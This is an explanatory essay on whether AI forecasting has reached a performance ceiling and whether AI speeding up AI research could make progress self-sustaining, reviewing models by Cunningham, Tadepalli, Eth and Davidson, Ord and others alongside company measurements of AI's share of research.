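The two-week limit may be less certain than textbooks suggest. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of an earlier DeepMind model, GraphCast, to make its forecasts match the weather that followed. Errors at ten days fell by 86 per cent, and some skill lasted beyond 30 days. They used the later weather to choose the starting conditions, so this was not a real forecast. Some of the adjustments also only corrected for GraphCast's own faults. When they put the same conditions into a different model, its errors fell by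 at most 21 per cent.

Weather forecasting supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that there is a limit to performance, and Chollet's claim that external tools are powerful. It also gives us reason to doubt that experts are near the limit just because they are skilled. Richardson was among the best meteorologists of his day, yet much of the difference between his forecasts and later ones came from calculating faster than his brain could.

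### Have AI forecasters reached the limit in politics?

The best human forecasters were still ahead of AI in early 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 in October 2025, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters still led and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

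In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters on the institute's test. Half of the test's questions come from data series such as share prices, and AI had matched superforecasters on those in May. The rest come from prediction markets and similar platforms, where people bet on or estimate the chance of an event. A system by Cassi was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on these questions.

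Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim. In its work for clients, the company has not found language models equal to its superforecasters, but it calls the sample small, and it sells the superforecasters' forecasts. A re-analysis, *The copier line*, points out that each market question in the test comes with the market's own estimate from ten days before the forecast is due, so a system could do fairly well by copying it. In that analysis, Cassi's system and the superforecasters had the two strongest results.

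On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI also took second and fifth places among hundreds of entrants. One AI developer turned $35 into $1.94 million on a prediction market in seven months. These gains are weak evidence of skill, because newspapers write about the traders who win. But if they were not luck, the market's prices did not reflect all the available information.

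Much of AI's advantage in forecasting seems to come from speed. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a system that was asked whether Americans' rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three helper programs and read 16 websites, and within five it gave a 7 per cent chance. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI company, estimates that a model can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, a system read Amharic election results from Ethiopia. The forecaster thinks AI still falls short of its best possible performance, partly because it cannot open some web pages that people can.

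None of these results shows whether the prediction that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people was right. The two would tie if both had reached the limit, but also if AI was still improving and happened to be at the human level when it was tested.

In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Daniel Reeves thinks forecasting is close to its limit, and he expects AI to become only slightly better at it than people. In 2010 he and his colleagues found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent for American football and 6 per cent for film takings. But he expects AI to far surpass people at most other things, and compares using forecasting to judge AI with using Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill.

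Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best people at about 70 per cent. He argues that sports matches are unusually hard to predict because leagues try to make them even. Experts' Brier scores on football are only 0.04 better than the score from always forecasting 50 per cent, while Metaculus's professionals, who answer mostly political questions, beat it by 0.13.

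Alexander also estimates how much room for improvement is left in forecasting, using a scale on which random guessing scores −20 and perfect foresight scores 100. Professional forecasters score about 35, and the best human team scores 40 to 50. He then bases his estimate of the next gain on the size of gains in other cases.

| If AI improves on the best people by as much as … | Score | Average forecast for an event that happens, if the market says 50% |
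|---|---|---|
| markets improved on simple models | 56 | 54% |
| the best team improved on other professionals | 65 | 56% |
| chess programs improved on champions | 85 | 62% |

The scores are rough, and Alexander says he relied partly on AI for the arithmetic. None of the three comparisons measures how predictable politics is. Still, even the most optimistic row leaves a great deal of uncertainty, which is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view than to the idea that a machine could foresee everything.

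Some people also have a stronger claim than others to being near the limit. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. The results so far cover standard questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions. Governments need answers to such questions when they choose a policy, but nobody yet knows how close people or machines are to the best possible answers.

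### Which ceiling would an improving system meet first?

Forecasting has a ceiling in the events themselves, but an AI system that improves itself could stop for other reasons long before it reached one. Ord lists six kinds of ceiling:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner has to do experiments, can lose a game from a hopeless position, and cannot predict chaotic systems far ahead.
- **Intelligence for a given amount of resources.** The solar system has one star out of some 200 billion in the galaxy, and reaching the others would be slow.
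- **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
- **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may waste much of the computing power it uses.
- **Training data.** Some skills depend on information that nobody has written down or could collect quickly.
- **The starting system.** Its own weaknesses may stop progress before any of the other limits matter.

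In 2023 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that chips of the current type could become about 200 times as energy-efficient. That is between seven and eight doublings, so if efficiency doubled every two years, chips would reach the limit in about 15 years. That would end one source of gains, but engineers might then switch to another type of chip, as algorithm researchers switched methods when the laser method for multiplying matrices stopped producing gains.

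The ceilings for data and algorithms are harder to estimate. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make current systems good at everything. Much recent progress came from training on tasks that a computer can grade, and he thinks ability may level off on tasks with no clear way to score an answer. Two self-improving systems that start with different designs or data could therefore stop at different levels.

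Ord's simplest equation for growth towards a ceiling, K, is:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

The second term is tiny while capability, A, is small, and cancels the first when A reaches the ceiling, K. If k is 0.1 and the ceiling is 1,000, capability grows by 9.9 per cent a year when A is 10, by 5 per cent when A is 500, and by 1 per cent when A is 900. With the same k and a ceiling of a million, it grows by almost exactly 10 per cent a year at all three points. At A = 10, the two cases differ by a tenth of a percentage point, much less than the uncertainty in any current measure of AI progress.

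## Is AI speeding up AI research enough for progress to sustain itself?

While AI systems remain far from any ceiling, their progress depends on how much each improvement helps researchers find the next one. Better algorithms let a company train a more capable model on the same computers, and its researchers then use that model to write code, run experiments and look for better algorithms.

AI is already speeding up AI development on a small scale. Whitfill and Wu note in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent. But by a common estimate, algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and at that rate ordinary progress saves 1 per cent about every three days.

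### How strong does the loop have to be?

Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of the loop as a product of three elasticities. AI progress sustains its own acceleration if:

return to research × (% more research effort per 1% more capability) × (% more capability per 1% more efficiency) > 1

Here the return to research is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Research effort combines the work of people and AI systems with the computing power they use for experiments.

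Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 because efficiency and effort both seem to have tripled each year. Staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In Epoch's data, doubling the computing power used for training adds about 4.5 points, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same.

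They have almost no direct evidence of how much a better model adds to research effort, so they calculate how much it would have to add for progress to sustain itself, which is about 15 per cent per ECI point. Doubling efficiency makes models 4.5 points better. At that rate, those models would double research effort, and the extra effort would double efficiency again. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

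The estimate of the actual effect comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff, who by 2026 put their gain from using Claude at about fourfold. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than that model, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9 per cent per point, compounded.

At 9 per cent per point, the product of the three elasticities is about 0.56. If new staff made the algorithms 1 per cent more efficient, the better models would add another 0.56 per cent, that gain would add 0.32 per cent, and so on, until the total reached about 2.3 per cent. This feedback would more than double the benefit of extra people and computers, but progress would slow down if companies stopped adding them.

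### How firm are these numbers?

The threshold depends on how fast algorithms are improving, and published estimates of that rate vary widely. The table uses four estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected. The last column shows the result of applying their formula to each, with everything else unchanged. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

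| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5 times | 18% |
| Pretraining in general | 3 times | 15% |
| All stages of development | 3.5 times | 13% |
| All stages, a 2026 estimate | 10 times | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, an effect of 9 per cent is already enough. But research effort may now be more than tripling each year, which would lower the return to research and raise the threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but nobody outside the companies knows how large that share is.

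The 9 per cent figure is also rough. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. That gain also describes people's own tasks, which are only part of what research requires. The survey was also about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16-point lead belongs to Claude Opus 4.8.

An average over 16 points can also hide a rising trend. If the first eight points made staff 1.5 times as productive and the next eight brought the total to four times, each of the later points raised productivity by about 13 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the effect has been growing, and do not rule out that it will pass the threshold soon.

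METR's November study of Anthropic does not clearly show that AI is speeding up research enough for progress to sustain itself. Employees using the best internal model estimated that it made them 12 times as productive. That would be enough for a 16-point lead, which requires a gain of about nine times at 15 per cent per point. But the internal model probably scores higher than Claude Opus 4.8, so the required gain is probably larger. A 20-point lead would require a gain of 16 times. METR also gave the employees' estimates little weight, and Anthropic's models were improving only 1.9 times as fast as before.

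Better algorithms may also be a poor substitute for more computers. A study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that many past improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme case, an improvement would be useless until a company had a big enough computer, so a company with a fixed number of chips would soon stop gaining. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for this pattern, that researchers looked for methods suited to large runs because they expected ever larger computers. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do.

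AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model requires two processes that take 50 hours each. If AI makes one of them ten times as fast, the total falls from 100 hours to 55, and no further improvement to that process can bring the total below 50. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI cannot improve limit it.

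### More tasks or cheaper work?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, doubts that research effort is a single quantity. If it were, enough first-year computing students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead treats research as a collection of tasks that are all necessary, and distinguishes progress in capability, the share of those tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do.

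If the numbers of people and computers stay fixed, progress can sustain its own acceleration only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough. Efficiency alone fails because people still have to do the remaining tasks. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, and computing power is unlimited, the most research that L people can produce is:

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks (how well one can make up for another), which Tadepalli puts at 0.61. At that value, if AI can do half the tasks, research can rise at most sixfold, however cheap AI becomes. If it can do nine-tenths of them, the limit is about 370-fold.

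Greater AI capability alone isn't enough for progress to sustain itself, because the same computers have to cover more tasks. If a company has 50 researchers and enough computing power to do the work of 100 more, it can't get more research done than 150 people could, even if AI can do almost every research task.

Tadepalli measures each kind of progress against the growth of research effort, which gives two returns that both have to exceed 1:

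efficiency return = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability return = (k × s × growth of the time horizon) / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

Efficiency grew at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year, or about 2.5-fold, and staff numbers at 0.86, or about 2.4-fold. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an efficiency return of 1.07.

Calculating the capability return requires an estimate of how many research tasks AI takes over each year, which nobody has measured directly. Tadepalli infers it from METR's time horizon, which grew at a rate of 1.93. The constant k describes how much work there is in progressively longer tasks. At the main estimate of k, 1.31, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that still needed people. If people were doing half of all the work before, they would do 20 per cent after one doubling and 8 per cent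 after two. The share s, 46 per cent, is the part of the horizon's growth that came from better software rather than more computing power. Together these figures give a capability return of about 3.45.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs.

| Return | Main estimate | Median of simulations | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
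| Efficiency | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Progress accelerates by itself in 49 per cent of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability that it will happen, because the figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The comparison between the returns on efficiency and capability is more reliable. Efficiency has the lower return in 80 per cent of simulations. It is the only obstacle to self-acceleration in 37 per cent, while capability is the only obstacle in 7 per cent.

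Efficiency is more likely to be the limit because its return is barely above 1, while the capability return would have to fall by more than two-thirds to drop below 1. The capability return falls to about 1.4 if either k or σ has the lowest value in Tadepalli's range, and to about 0.5 if both do.

The efficiency return is uncertain mainly because its four sources give different estimates. Tadepalli gives half the weight to a study of the falling price of running models, which found that better algorithms brought a gain of about 3.2-fold a year, and splits the rest between studies of language-model training, image recognition, and improvements that work equally well at any scale. The last source gives a gain of only about 9 per cent a year. Without it, the efficiency return would be about 1.2. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether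 progress accelerates, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

The capability return may be less certain than the simulations suggest. The estimate of k relies on just 15 METR tasks that take people more than four hours. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much research lacks. If the horizon on real research tasks grew less than a third as fast as on METR's tasks, capability would become the tighter limit. Naam's reading of OpenAI's internal data makes this a serious possibility.

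Tadepalli's model also doesn't fully capture AI that is better than the best people at choosing what to investigate. It treats this ability only as cheaper work on a task people can already do. The model may therefore underestimate the chance of an explosion driven by better judgement.

### What if AI could do all the research?

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider what would happen once AI could do every task in AI research, with a fixed number of computers. They think each improvement in AI would probably speed up research enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding further improvements, and that AI could become dramatically more advanced within months.

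Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how much of the research AI does. If AI does all of it, doubling AI's efficiency doubles research effort, and progress accelerates if the return to research is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues instead describe AI as an assistant, based on the help it gave up to 2026, and calculate that doubling its efficiency raises research effort by only about 48 per cent. Both could be right, since they describe different uses of AI.

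They also disagree about the return to research. Tadepalli lists Eth and Davidson's range as 1 to 4. Other studies give central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 or 1.3 for image recognition and 1.89 for language models. With full automation, progress would still slow down at a value of 0.83 but would accelerate sharply at 1.89.

Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, or fourfold a year. They chose a figure between the estimates of two studies. One found that training efficiency doubled every eight months, but left out improvements made after pretraining. The other found that the cost of running models halved about every four months, but part of that fall came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. If efficiency grows fourfold a year and research effort threefold, the return is about 1.3, or about 1.6 with Tadepalli's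 slower growth in effort. A modest change in either growth rate can move the return across the threshold.

Full automation could also raise the speed of research without any later acceleration. Eth and Davidson expect that companies could soon run at least ten times as many AI researchers as there are leading human ones, and probably far more. Even with a return below 1, that would cause a burst of progress before growing difficulty slowed it down.

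### Can more researchers make up for too few experiments?

Even with more researchers, a shortage of computing power may limit AI research. AI companies use a great deal of computing power to test ideas. By one estimate, experiments used about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs used the other 10 per cent. If AI multiplied the number of researchers tenfold and the number of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have a tenth as much computing power for experiments.

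Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well researchers' thinking can replace computing power, using the elasticity of substitution between the two. Careful researchers might need fewer experiments because they choose better ones, but some ideas may be impossible to judge without a large test. If the elasticity is above 1, extra researchers can keep making up for a shortage of computing power, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress however many researchers there are.

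The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and Whitfill and Wu measured how much more of it companies used per employee in response. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means researchers and computing power can easily replace each other.

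Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption and got the opposite result. They assumed that researchers need experiments almost as large as the newest models, because a method that works on a small model can fail on a large one. If a company has ten times as much computing power but its newest model is also ten times as large, it can run no more of these experiments than before. Counting experiments this way, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. At zero, doubling the number of researchers without adding experiments would produce no extra progress.

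The data are too limited to show which assumption is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and many of the salaries and chip prices are estimates. The study also assumes that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, but in the later estimate for OpenAI, experiments used nine times as much as final training runs. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

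Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms would ease the shortage of computing power by reducing how much each experiment needs. That works if researchers keep experimenting on models of about the same capability. If they always need to test models close to the newest ones, more efficient algorithms make those models more capable too, and each experiment still uses the same share of the company's computing power. A better solution would be to learn more from small experiments. If AI became steadily better than people at predicting how a method will work at full scale, a fixed number of chips could support a growing number of useful tests.

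Better models also bring in revenue and investment, which companies can use to buy more chips for training the next models. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop could make progress self-sustaining even if better algorithms alone could not. It is slower, though, because it requires building chip factories, power stations and data centres.

### How long does each round take?

Even with enough computers, each round of improvement takes time. The growth equation leaves out this generation time, but Ord shows that generation time determines whether growth could have a vertical asymptote, where capability passes every finite level before a fixed date.

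Suppose capability, A, starts at 1 and grows continuously according to dA/dt = A², with t in years. It reaches infinity after one year. If improvements instead arrive once a year and each adds A², capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in five years. This growth is faster than any exponential, but capability is still finite after any number of years because each improvement adds a finite amount.

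To reach infinity by a fixed date, a system would have to complete infinitely many rounds before then, so the rounds would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough for their total length to stay finite. Halving each time is enough, as in Yudkowsky's example of engineers who run on their own chips. If the rounds instead take one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit, but so slowly that the first million rounds take only about 14 years.

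Ord proves that progress can have a vertical asymptote only if the lengths of all the rounds of improvement add up to a finite time and their gains add up to infinity. Even enormous gains per round cannot make up for rounds that get shorter too slowly. If the rounds get shorter fast enough, the same small gain each time is sufficient.

Real rounds seem unlikely to shrink this way. Improving the method for pretraining takes months, and replacing today's chipmaking machines could take decades. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that software accounts for only a small part of the model's capability. Ord therefore expects growth to stop accelerating once AI can no longer shorten the rounds much. He thinks AI companies should perhaps have to report their generation times. Progress could still be fast without an asymptote, since even a constant tenfold speed-up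 would fit ten years of research into one.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the delay with a reproduction number, which resembles the neutron count in Yudkowsky's reactor:

R = extra research productivity from better AI / loss of productivity as research gets harder

If R is above 1, a small extra gain in capability grows from one round to the next. Its growth rate cannot exceed ln R divided by the length of a round, however many researchers and computers a company adds. If R is 1.2 and a round takes six months, the gain takes at least 1.9 years to double. If a round takes one month, the gain could double in just under four months.

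In this model, hiring more people and buying more chips speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number, R, so fast progress does not show that AI is amplifying itself. A company with R slightly above 1, meanwhile, might not notice any acceleration for some time. One company's figures can also leave out feedback that runs through its rivals. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each also gains 0.4 from the other's discoveries. Neither would accelerate alone, but together they have an R of 1.1. This resembles Hanson's view that growth depends on improvements that spread between many groups. Burtsev does not estimate R for real companies.

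### What do AI companies measure?

The AI companies' own figures mostly measure how much work AI does, and seldom how much it speeds up research. Anthropic says each of its engineers added about eight times as much code to its software per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But Demirer and colleagues found that far more code led to only slightly more releases, so a rise in code is weak evidence of faster research.

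Anthropic has also tried to measure the share of research that AI does. In September 2026 it published an analysis that divided its work on models into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far Claude had taken over each. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and, as Tadepalli points out, did not publish them for individual tasks.

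The rise, though large, implies a lower capability return than the time horizon does. If Claude's share went from 1 to 26 per cent in six months, the share left to people fell from 99 to 74 per cent, a continuous rate of decline of about 0.58 a year. With the same allowance for growing computing power, Tadepalli's formula then gives a return of about 0.8. The period is short, and AI may be able to do tasks that Anthropic does not yet let it lead, but the result still gives some reason to doubt that capability is safely above the threshold.

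OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to step in on more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. The 100-fold growth in computing for coding agents shows that OpenAI finds them worth paying for, but it measures an input to research, not its results.

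AI shows some signs of getting better at deciding what to do. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview's were better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025. However, these were choices between next steps, which are much smaller decisions than choosing a research project.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers and had them attempt the whole projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended in much the same way. Two projects are too few to show how often agents fail, but the results fit the idea that research still includes essential tasks that AI does badly.

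Agents do better when they can check each improvement automatically, but their progress may soon level off. METR had an agent try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agent found cheap improvements at first but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. When people did the work, each 1 per cent gain cost about 2,500 dollars in labour, and returns fell much more slowly. The agent's results come from a single run, and a more capable model might find more improvements.

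A direct test would be to give some research teams a better model and compare their progress with that of similar teams using the old one. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest the cheaper approach of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the staff alone would hardly help, adding AI researchers would probably hardly help either. As of September 2026, no company had published even the share of its research budget spent on running AI.
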